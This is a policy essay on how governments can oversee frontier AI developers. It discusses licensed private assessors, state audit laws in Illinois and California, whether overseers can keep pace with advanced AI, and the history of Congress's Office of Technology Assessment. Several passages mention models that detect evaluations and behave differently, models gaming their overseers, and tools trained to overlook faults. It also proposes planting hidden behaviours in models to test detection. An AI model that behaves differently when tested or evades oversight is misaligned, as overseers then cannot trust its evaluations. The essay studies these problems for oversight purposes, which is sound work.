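People who doubt that government can build its own expertise often point to fixed pay scales and slow hiring. Ball mentions both only in a footnote, where he adds that the British and American AI institutes had by most accounts recruited able staff. He does not count hiring among the problems that only governments have, and he bases his case on other arguments.

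One argument for private assessors is that they may be easier to fund than a regulator. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has enforced controls on exports of advanced AI chips. Although both parties supported the controls, Ball reports that Congress never gave the bureau the funding it needed and that the bureau was working with outdated computer systems. A regulator for frontier AI might also be underfunded, while Ball expects private assessors to attract plenty of money from philanthropists. However, philanthropists have their own aims and can stop giving.

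Ball also thinks a single regulator would attract every interest group that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lobby the same office, for example to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work. He asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation. With several assessors, a small company that adapts existing models could choose one that specialises in such companies, and developers whose models anyone can download could have separate standards.

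Hadfield and Clark care most about invention. They expect that keeping AI under control will require new technology, some of it AI itself, and doubt that civil servants would create it even if governments hired the best engineers, because "this is just not what the public sector is good at". In their example, seven assessors check facial recognition systems for fairness to different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels of ordinary people to judge test cases. Each country licenses the assessors whose methods it trusts, and a small country can use work that a larger one has already checked.

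The best argument for licensing private assessors is that they would use a variety of methods. Researchers disagree about how to test a frontier model, and if everyone used a single official method, they could all miss the same problems. But a government can get this variety without letting developers choose among the methods. It could hire three testing companies itself and have all of them examine the same model.

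### Who can judge the assessors

The commission must decide whether an assessor is competent. A regulator can judge car safety by counting crashes, but nobody can rank AI assessors by the number of biological attacks their clients' models have made possible, because the aim is to prevent every such attack. A careless assessor could have a perfect record for years. The commission would therefore have to examine assessors' methods, which raises the same questions as reading a system card.

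Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would still need more technical experts of their own, and that their plan might ease the difficulty of recruiting them but would not remove it. The commission could probably manage with fewer experts than a regulator that tested every model itself, but those experts would need to be good enough to find mistakes in the work of specialists who do such testing every day.

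The assessors also depend for their income on the companies they assess. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis show the risk. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay. In the 1970s the large agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. American financial rules referred to the grades, so an issuer often needed a good one before banks or pension funds could buy its bonds. Before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and wanted the highest grade, AAA, for as much of each bundle as possible. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best result. An agency with more pessimistic assumptions lost the fee immediately, whereas a mistake would take years to discover and would mostly hurt investors. When house prices fell across the country, many AAA securities lost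 much of their value.

The agencies had also underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time, so some of the inaccurate grades were probably honest errors. That makes the example more worrying, because an outsider could not easily have told whether an agency was being lenient or had made a mistake.

AI assessors would face much the same incentives. The developer would choose and pay the assessor, and could switch to another. The public would bear most of the harm from a bad certificate, perhaps long after the assessor had collected its fee.

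Defenders reply that the rating agencies lacked the safeguards now proposed for assessors. Hadfield and Clark say that the law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for errors and that no government body formally oversaw them. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised certain agencies since 1975. Congress gave it power to supervise them in 2006, but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or their methods. Either way, nobody in government checked whether the ratings were any good, whereas the licensing commission would check the assessors' work.

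Ball would discourage leniency by penalising all of an assessor's clients together. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient assessor, and one of B's models causes a major harm that the assessor should have prevented. The commission would revoke the assessor's licence, and both companies would lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid an assessor known to be lenient.

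The strength of that reason depends on how much money is at stake and how likely revocation is. Suppose a lenient assessor saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delays, and losing the protection would cost the developer $500 million. Choosing the lenient assessor still saves money on average unless it raises the yearly chance of revocation by more than 4 percentage points, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. The deterrent therefore works only if the commission is fairly likely to notice leniency and willing to act on it. The commission may be reluctant to act if there are only two or three assessors, because revoking one licence could strip protection from a large part of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the penalty "a blunt instrument" and intends it for serious misconduct, so an assessor that was only slightly too lenient would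 have less to fear.

Hadfield and Clark add that assessors would watch their rivals and expose those that cheated, and that the government would have fewer organisations to supervise, perhaps five or ten assessors instead of a thousand companies. Having fewer to supervise helps where many companies use AI, as in banking or hiring, but this advantage largely disappears at the frontier, where there are only a few developers. An assessor with only two clients would also depend heavily on keeping both, and Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of assessors.

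Rules on conflicts of interest might help. Ball suggests making an assessor's staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people who have recently worked in the industry off its board, and limiting the proportion of its staff with an industry background. A government could go further by assigning assessors to developers by lot and paying the assessors from a common fund. That would remove most of the temptation to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Ball and Hadfield and Clark count on to keep costs down and encourage new methods.

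All these safeguards need a capable public body to enforce them, and Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Hadfield and Clark write that the regulator's oversight was "grossly underfunded" and that government inspectors had repeatedly reported the weaknesses before the crashes. If Congress underfunds public agencies, as Ball complains, it could underfund the licensing commission too.

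### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result.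 No public body licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice.

Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can impose security measures, such as making auditors read documents on its premises and restricting their notes. Auditors then report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, describe any important departures, and assess the developer's internal controls.

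Auditing a developer's compliance is a narrower task than judging whether a model is dangerous. The Act requires a developer to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied with a weak framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer decides what to redact, but only for permitted reasons such as protecting trade secrets or national security, and must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report, but the Act entitles officials only to the redacted copy. The Act also requires the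 two offices to review reports of critical safety incidents, but does not require them to review audits.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers must also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, and those fees could in principle pay for some technical staff.

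### California licenses the auditors

California's SB 813 began much closer to Ball's plan. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. Certification might have given developers a legal presumption in their favour in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Fathom was the bill's official source, and by January 2026 the plan included a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

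The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no new commission. Instead, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them by the start of 2028. These organisations must have enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. They too may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to use them. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that met the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer gains far less by volunteering than Ball thought necessary.

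California will therefore license auditors without requiring developers to hire them, while Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, but neither law requires it. California's agency must also convene working groups to help write the standards and criteria for judging assessors. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the people who know most about testing frontier models will help decide who is fit to test their employers.

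Other governments are at an earlier stage. Fathom (2026) welcomed a Virginia law that orders a legislative commission to study independent verification, and later reported that Connecticut's legislature had approved a voluntary pilot. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft in June 2026 under which CAISSI, which already tests frontier models, would license organisations to monitor them for catastrophic risk. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the organisation would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create what Fathom calls a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers.

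## The case that overseers will fall behind advanced AI

A fourth view holds that hiring more public experts, outside advisers and licensed assessors, or paying them better, will not close the gap, because AI systems are advancing beyond people's ability to judge them. People who hold this view can agree that governments are short of staff, but they think even a fully staffed regulator would eventually be unable to understand the systems it was examining.

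The most systematic version of the argument is in Rost's April 2026 comparison of six ways of governing AI. Oversight assumes that overseers can evaluate for themselves what they oversee, a condition Rost calls cognitive comparability. Its absence is easy to confuse with information asymmetry, in which a company knows much more than its regulator. A regulator can overcome an information asymmetry by getting the documents, because its staff can understand them, but without cognitive comparability the staff still cannot tell from the documents what the system will do.

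### Six dimensions and six cases

Rost took six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and turned each into a question about an arrangement for governing AI:

- Legitimacy: does it justify its decisions in terms that the people bound by them could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: can an independent body find out what the governed party did, make it explain itself and impose consequences?
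- Corrigibility: can somebody outside the system correct, limit or stop it?
- Non-domination: can the people affected challenge and overturn decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- Institutional resilience: if one part breaks down, do the others keep working?

Each answer is rated strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost lists the cases roughly in order of how far the AI's abilities exceed its overseers', starting with the sentencing software that American judges consult and ending with frontier developers' voluntary safety promises. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are a popular model for governing AI, though they do not govern it themselves.

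| Dimension | Sentencing software | US regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | AISI | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
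| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The best-known sentencing program, COMPAS, predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Any competent statistician could assess it, but its vendor treats the method as a trade secret, so a law forcing disclosure would remove most of the difficulty. With medical AI, the difficulty is the number of products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Its reviewers can understand any one of them but struggle to keep up with them all, particularly after the agency cut its workforce by about 15%.

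Disclosure helps less with frontier models than with nuclear plants. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the engineers who built the plant, but nobody can count a model's abilities. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. An evaluator with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may therefore still be unable to predict what it will do in use. Under voluntary commitments, developers write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. Rost calls this self-referential opacity and argues that publishing more will not fix it, because no outsider is responsible for acting on the information.

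Rost's distinction depends on whether the governed party can adapt to scrutiny. A sentencing formula does not change when somebody reads it, while a model may change its behaviour and a company may change its own rules. But self-referential opacity has little to do with how capable the models are. A developer that judged itself would escape scrutiny even if its models were simple, and a regulator with legal powers could stop it from judging itself without being as capable as the models. The claim that overseers are falling behind rests on the other two difficulties, that nobody can measure a model's abilities directly and that models respond to tests.

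### How much the ratings can support

The ratings are weak evidence for that claim. Rost assigned all 36 alone, using a framework Rost had earlier developed for superintelligent AI, and accepts that another analyst might reasonably reverse the borderline ones. Among the five arrangements that actually govern AI, the number of dimensions rated strained or failing is 3 for sentencing, 1 for medical devices, 3 for the EU AI Act, 4 for AISI and 6 for voluntary commitments. Most of the trend comes from voluntary commitments, and Rost concedes that the other four numbers would not support even a hypothesis.

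Differences in institutional maturity could also explain the pattern, since ordering the cases by maturity would fit about as well as ordering them by capability, as Rost acknowledges. The FDA has regulated since 1906 and can order recalls, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023 and are unenforceable. AISI's failing grade for corrigibility reflects its lack of power to stop a release. If Parliament granted that power, the grade would rise even though AISI's staff would understand the models no better.

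Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for other analysts to test, and thinks the findings most likely to hold up are the models' response to tests and the lack of anything countable, like a centrifuge. Even if both hold up, ordinary reform could still achieve a lot. An official can order a shutdown without knowing how a model works, so better laws would improve corrigibility whether or not officials keep up with the technology. Deciding when to order one is harder and requires understanding the technology.

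### Producing a result and checking it

A regulator has to check a developer's claims, not match its skill at building models, and checking can be far easier than producing. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

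The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using only polynomials. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches space around a point. If the determinant is never zero, one can reverse the map in the neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture was that one can then reverse it everywhere at once. The counterexample takes three numbers:

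F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so the condition holds. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are zero, so only the z in the first entry remains and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). The point (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives the same output. The output's third entry, for instance, is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since two inputs give the same output, nobody can work back from the output to a single input, and the conjecture fails.

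Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. More than a thousand terms in the determinant had to cancel, far more than there were coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The mathematician and the model were both from Anthropic, but others could check the result without trusting the company.

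Nobody had to understand the example, either. Tao wrote a long post explaining why it works and still lacked "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of one step. A regulator could often accept that gap in understanding, since it mainly needs to know whether a claim is true.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that the two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each and that the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC received 1,665, even with a limit of five per author.

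STOC still lets authors use AI if they disclose it, and lets reviewers use it with the authors' consent. But authors must now put their names on their submissions, make them public, and appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the merits of the proof.

The papers may still be correct and within the reviewers' ability to check. But the reviewers are short of time, and they can no longer assume that whoever wrote a proof understood it and would probably have noticed a mistake. Regulators could adopt the same remedy by requiring the people who sign a safety report to explain it in person, which would be especially useful if an AI had drafted it.

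### Which kind a safety claim resembles

One successful test is enough to show that a model is dangerous, just as one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. If a tester gets a model to break into a network, others can repeat the attack to check the result.

A claim that a model is safe is more like the conjecture, because it covers every user, request and tool the model might have. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks and none works. If those attacks were a random sample of what real attackers would try, the testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.3%. That could still mean up to about 3,000 successes in a million real attempts. Attackers also do not choose at random, and the calculation assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

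Developers cannot show that a frontier model is safe in the way that mathematicians can settle a universal claim, with a proof that a program like Isabelle can check. This is partly because nobody has defined safe behaviour precisely enough to prove anything about it.

Most safety reports mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. An inspector with access to the company can readily confirm that it ran a certain test, that a filter blocks a certain request, or that only a few employees can copy the model. Checking the overall conclusion that the remaining risk is low takes expert judgement, as checking a long proof does, but there are no rules of logic to check it against. Officials are therefore likely to become unable to assess the conclusion well before they become unable to check the details.

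### Overseers with AI of their own

The main reply is that overseers can use AI too. In an automated evaluation, a program gives a model tasks, records what the model does and marks the results, either against known answers or by having another model judge them. AISI publishes software for this called Inspect. Designing a good test takes skilled people, but they can then run it on the next model with little extra work.

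*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) recommends automated evaluation to limit the cost of oversight if many more companies reach the frontier, provided the tests are good enough. That is a demanding condition, and the essay is a proposal without results. Caputo also observes that many evaluations measure what a model can do but don't establish how that ability would lead to harm. And a model that recognises tests can presumably recognise automated ones, which is why Rost expects public testing software to lose its value against such models.

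In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues from history that agencies have to adopt the tools of those they regulate. In 1869 Massachusetts created the first expert railway commission, whose specialists used the industry's own methods: statistics, standardised accounts and the telegraph. In the 1930s the Social Security Administration used punched cards to register 26 million workers in four months. This pattern ended with the internet, which companies rebuilt themselves around while government mostly put its existing forms online. Regulated companies now have tools that their regulators cannot match, and Caputo expects advanced AI to widen this gap unless agencies adopt it. American agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, though the number of uses is weak evidence of how well they work.

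Caputo focuses mainly on how courts, Congress and the public oversee agencies, but much of the argument also applies to overseeing developers. In one proposal, congressional staff would use an AI system to examine the technical record behind a new rule, asking which assumptions an estimate depends on and how it would change under different ones. They could examine a system card in a similar way.

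The argument depends on the cost of overseeing government, which Caputo thinks has historically grown at least as fast as government's complexity. AI might change that, because checking work generally takes less effort than producing it, and because an auditor can reuse a test on many systems and apply it to every decision instead of a sample. This is plausible for the parts of a safety report that an inspector can confirm, but much less so for the conclusion that a model is safe, because checking that conclusion may be harder than anything the developer did to produce it.

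Officials may also stop checking the software's recommendations. Caputo suggests recording how often reviewers overrule the software. An official who never overrules it, or who approves its recommendations faster than anyone could read them, is not really reviewing them.

### When the tools come from the companies

Critics can answer that the best tools come from the companies under review. A regulator that used a developer's model to examine that developer's next one would depend on the company for the tool's access, price and behavior. Caputo calls this vendor capture, and warns that suppliers may resist audits by citing trade secrets, or make it expensive to switch to a competitor.

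Even leading experts accept this kind of help. STOC 2026 offered authors the option of having their papers checked by a tool based on Google's Gemini. According to Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, three of the four researchers running the experiment worked at Google. Google's involvement did little harm to the authors, because they could see for themselves whether an alleged mistake was real.

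Officials can use a developer's AI tools fairly safely to look for danger in other models, but should be wary of relying on them to certify safety. If a developer's model finds a flaw, officials can reproduce it, and it hardly matters who made the tool. If it finds nothing, they have to trust that the search was thorough. The tool may have the same blind spots as the model it is examining, or its developer may have trained it, deliberately or not, to overlook certain faults.

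A second opinion from a rival company's model would add little if both companies trained their models on similar text by similar methods, because the second model might approve whatever the first one approved. Goldman's point about experts who agree applies here too. Caputo's own remedies are rights to audit suppliers, contracts that let agencies switch suppliers, staff who can evaluate the tools, and publicly built AI for core functions. Apart from the contract terms, these all require skilled public employees. AI may let a government manage with fewer experts, but the government will still need some to decide which AI to trust.

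### What would show the gap widening or narrowing

Governments could measure part of the gap between overseers and advanced AI. One team could plant faults in a model, such as a hidden behaviour or a disabled safeguard, and a second team could look for them with the best tools available, without knowing what kind or how many there were. If the second team found 16 of 20 faults this year but, on the same budget, found only 9 of 20 in a more capable model next year, that would be good evidence that the gap was widening. A steady or rising score would suggest that it was not, at least for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

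Under Caputo's proposed test, the plan fails if the cost of an audit rises in proportion to the model's complexity. Complexity has no agreed unit, so it may be more practical to record how long an outside body takes to confirm or refute a developer's claim, and how much that costs. Public testers could also write down before each release what they expect the model to do, and check how often they are wrong.

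Rost lists findings that would count against the argument about opacity, such as a highly capable AI that is opaque only because of commercial secrecy, or a weak AI that games its overseers. A program that predicts how proteins fold may be far better at that task than its overseers, but it does not react to scrutiny, and Rost hypothesizes that disclosure would be enough to govern it. If so, the danger comes from systems that respond strategically to oversight, and superior ability alone would not make a system ungovernable.

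Separating lack of ability from weak institutions would take a different kind of evidence. If a regulator with strong powers, good access and plenty of skilled staff still kept misjudging models, lack of ability, the pessimists' explanation, would become much more likely. The EU AI Office now has the powers, but its early mistakes could as easily come from a shortage of staff.

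## Can a legislature keep independent technical advice?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress for two decades, and even the congressman who argued for closing it in 1995 said it had done a good job. Its history therefore makes it fairly easy to separate whether a legislature's own experts can give sound technical advice from whether the legislature will keep paying for it.

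Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, mainly so that it would no longer depend on the executive branch's experts, the problem Senator Bartlett had raised in the 1960s. In the House debate, Representative Charles Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS, part of the Library of Congress, was itself a candidate to take over OTA's work. OTA mainly produced technology assessments, which were structured studies for lawmakers of what a technology may do and what the policy options are.

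### How OTA worked

Twelve members of Congress governed OTA, six from each chamber and six from each party, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. This board appointed the director for up to six years and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes how a study went from request to publication:

1. The chair of a committee asked for it, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board and the director could also propose studies.
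2. OTA's staff checked that they had the resources and that interest was broad and bipartisan, and the board decided whether to go ahead.
3. A project team did the research, with an advisory panel of experts and interested parties that met two or three times to criticise the work.
4. Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release to the committee and then the public.

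A full assessment took one to two years. The panels did not have to agree, and OTA's own staff were responsible for the conclusions.

OTA set out options without recommending one. *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (Blair, 2006) contrasts this with the approach of the National Academies, the private non-profit bodies that Congress often asks for scientific advice. Blair had been a manager at OTA and by then worked for the Academies. After a large blackout, Blair explains, a committee of the Academies would try to agree on engineering changes to make the grid more reliable. OTA would have compared several futures for the electricity industry, from central control to full deregulation, and explained who would gain and lose under each. Members of Congress would then have chosen among them, much as Dahl wanted.

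From 1985 the law capped OTA's permanent staff at 143. Counts of about 190 or 200 seem to include temporary staff or contractors. Two-thirds of the staff were researchers, 58% of the researchers had doctorates, and about 40% were specialists hired temporarily for particular studies. In Collins and Evans's terms, the permanent staff could supply much of the interactional expertise and bring in contributory expertise as each subject required. OTA's last full-year budget was $21.97 million, before a mid-year cut of $650,000. It produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

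### Lie detectors and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan issued a directive that widened the use of polygraphs to find officials who leaked secrets. The House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether the machines worked, and OTA published a review of the research that November. OTA found some evidence that polygraphs could help in investigating a particular crime, but very little to support using them to screen employees in general. In ten studies of real investigations, examiners on average correctly identified 86% of guilty people but also judged 19% of innocent people to be lying.

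OTA warned that false accusations would be most common in screening, because few of the people tested would be guilty. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 employees, ten of whom have leaked secrets, and the average error rates from the investigations apply. The examiners would catch about nine of the ten leakers but also accuse about 188 of the 990 honest employees. Fewer than 5% of those accused would be guilty. A legislator who had heard only that polygraphs catch 86% of liars might have voted for mass screening.

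In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from screening workers with lie detectors. The Act was consistent with the findings of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), although others had also campaigned for it. It exempted government employers, even though the same statistical argument against screening applied to them, so Congress seems to have used the advice where it was politically convenient.

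OTA's work on missile defence had a worse reception. Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to shield the country from nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a background paper on the space weapons that the shield might use, written by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that neither public expectations nor national policy should depend on it.

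The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had three analysts review it. They commended it and advised him to keep it, which he did. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, that experts at the programme's office and at Los Alamos disputed Carter's accuracy, and that the paper disclosed sensitive information. A senator reading this in 1984 had Goldman's problem, because two groups of physicists disagreed and each had been accused of bias. OTA had given Congress an opinion from outside the Pentagon, but could not get the Pentagon's supporters to trust that opinion.

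Congress kept funding the programme. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, later said reading OTA's work could have saved taxpayers $25 billion. The estimate assumes that members who read the paper would have voted against the programme. Many supported missile defence for reasons a technical paper would not have changed, such as its value in bargaining with the Soviet Union. Carter was right that a near-perfect shield was a remote prospect, but that did not establish how much a partial one would be worth.

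In both studies, OTA examined what a device could do. In 1970, the economist Larry Ruff had told a House subcommittee that technology assessment was conceptually impossible because nobody can trace all of an invention's effects on society. His objection is serious when the task is to predict what AI will do to employment by 2040. It is much weaker when the task is to check whether a test of a model supports the developer's conclusion, which is closer to what OTA did with the polygraph.

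### The charges against OTA

Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, gave duplication as the main reason for closing OTA. He said CRS and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, both had scientists and could do the same work.

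The record does not support him. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had sat on OTA's board since 1987, pointed out in a speech that only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, and that GAO had relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies (quoted in Duffany 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). The stronger evidence comes from after OTA closed. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years later, and had published only 16 by April 2020. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more reports, 59 in 1997 and 1998 compared with the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress, but the number was back to normal by 2001–02. If other bodies had already been doing OTA's work, its closure should not have left a gap. However, the Congressional Research Service cautions that demand for scientific advice may simply have fallen.

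The charge that OTA was slow is largely true. Its reports commonly took 18 months or longer, and some arrived after Congress had decided. OTA partly made up for this with briefings, testimony and short papers, and its polygraph review appeared eight months after Reagan's directive. The alternatives were no faster. Blair put the average National Academies study at 18 months as well, after six to nine months of contracting. Delay matters more for frontier AI. A committee that had requested a full assessment after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 would receive it between mid-2027 and mid-2028, when developers will presumably have replaced the models involved. The report could still be useful on questions that change more slowly, such as what a failed attack proves about safety. OTA's polygraph review was still current when Congress passed its polygraph law five years later.

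Critics also said that OTA was biased towards Democrats. There was some truth in this in the early years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist was alleging that Senator Edward Kennedy was taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working at OTA. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party disputes as far as he could. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player", although Senator Jesse Helms said that year that its work on missile defence was "pernicious and distorted".

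OTA had a balanced board, but the questions it was asked to study could still favor one party. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and every House chair was a Democrat from the time OTA began work until 1995. Princeton's account says that the senior minority member usually joined in the request, which would have reduced the imbalance. A report for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, made the more basic criticism that deciding which effects of a technology to study involves values, so OTA's appearance of objectivity was partly misleading. That criticism applies to every kind of expert advice, and the Heritage Foundation did not think it a reason to close OTA. Even in attacking the missile paper, Heritage praised OTA's quality controls and asked for a congressional review of the office.

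Closing the office also could not have saved much money, because it cost little to run. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". Representative Houghton proposed keeping a smaller office inside CRS, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm CRS, and the final law left the plan out.

### Why so few members defended it

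Packard conceded in the same debate that OTA had "good, solid professionals", so the closure is poor evidence that a legislature's own experts cannot do the job. It shows that good work did not win OTA enough supporters. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* reports that Robert Filner, a former congressman, said Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, "had to cut something" and that OTA lacked political support.

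The Federation of American Scientists says OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. OTA's rules probably contributed. Ordinary members could not request a study, and no House Republican in 1995 had ever chaired a House committee while OTA existed. The new majority had to decide whether to pay for a service that most of its members had never been able to request. Grassley, who had watched OTA's work for eight years, wanted to keep it.

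Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote just after it closed that the office was small and had got lost in the rush to cut government. Thirty years later he told Duffany that its work on missile defence had also got it into trouble. A useful adviser will sometimes annoy powerful people, so a lasting office needs enough satisfied users to outvote them.

### Attempts to revive OTA

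Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could restart OTA just by funding it. Members have repeatedly tried to do this. The Congressional Research Service lists the attempts up to 2019, and Duffany and Will describe later ones.

| Year | Proposal | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill by Rush Holt, 87 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No vote |
| 2003 | Bill by Holt, 65 cosponsors | $20 million a year | No vote |
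| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year | No vote |
| 2011, 2014 | Amendments by Holt | $2.5 million each | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Amendment by Mark Takano | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2017 | Amendment by Takano | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2019 | House spending plan | $6 million | Final act left it out |
| 2025 | Request by 34 House Democrats | $6 million | No money |
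| 2026 | Bill by Takano, Foster and others | None stated | Introduced on 29 October |

By 2011, OTA's supporters had cut their request to about a ninth of its last budget and still lost, so cost was probably not the main obstacle. In 2019, Congress refused $6 million for OTA but added $40 million to GAO's budget, some of it for scientific staff. A review Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) contributed to that decision. The review recommended strengthening GAO and CRS, and did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had declined to revive it for more than two decades.

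Support also became more partisan. The 2019 revival bill had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican. Its successors had 31 and then 11 cosponsors, all Democrats.

The bill of October 2026 again has a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, who also works on frontier AI legislation. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release from Rep. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, Foster says that Congress has not been "adequately prepared to engage with complex technical issues". The proposed Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplication, and it could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year. These provisions respond to the old complaints about slowness and overlap. But the sponsors introduced the bill with about two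 months of the congressional session left, and if it does not pass by early January, they will have to reintroduce it.

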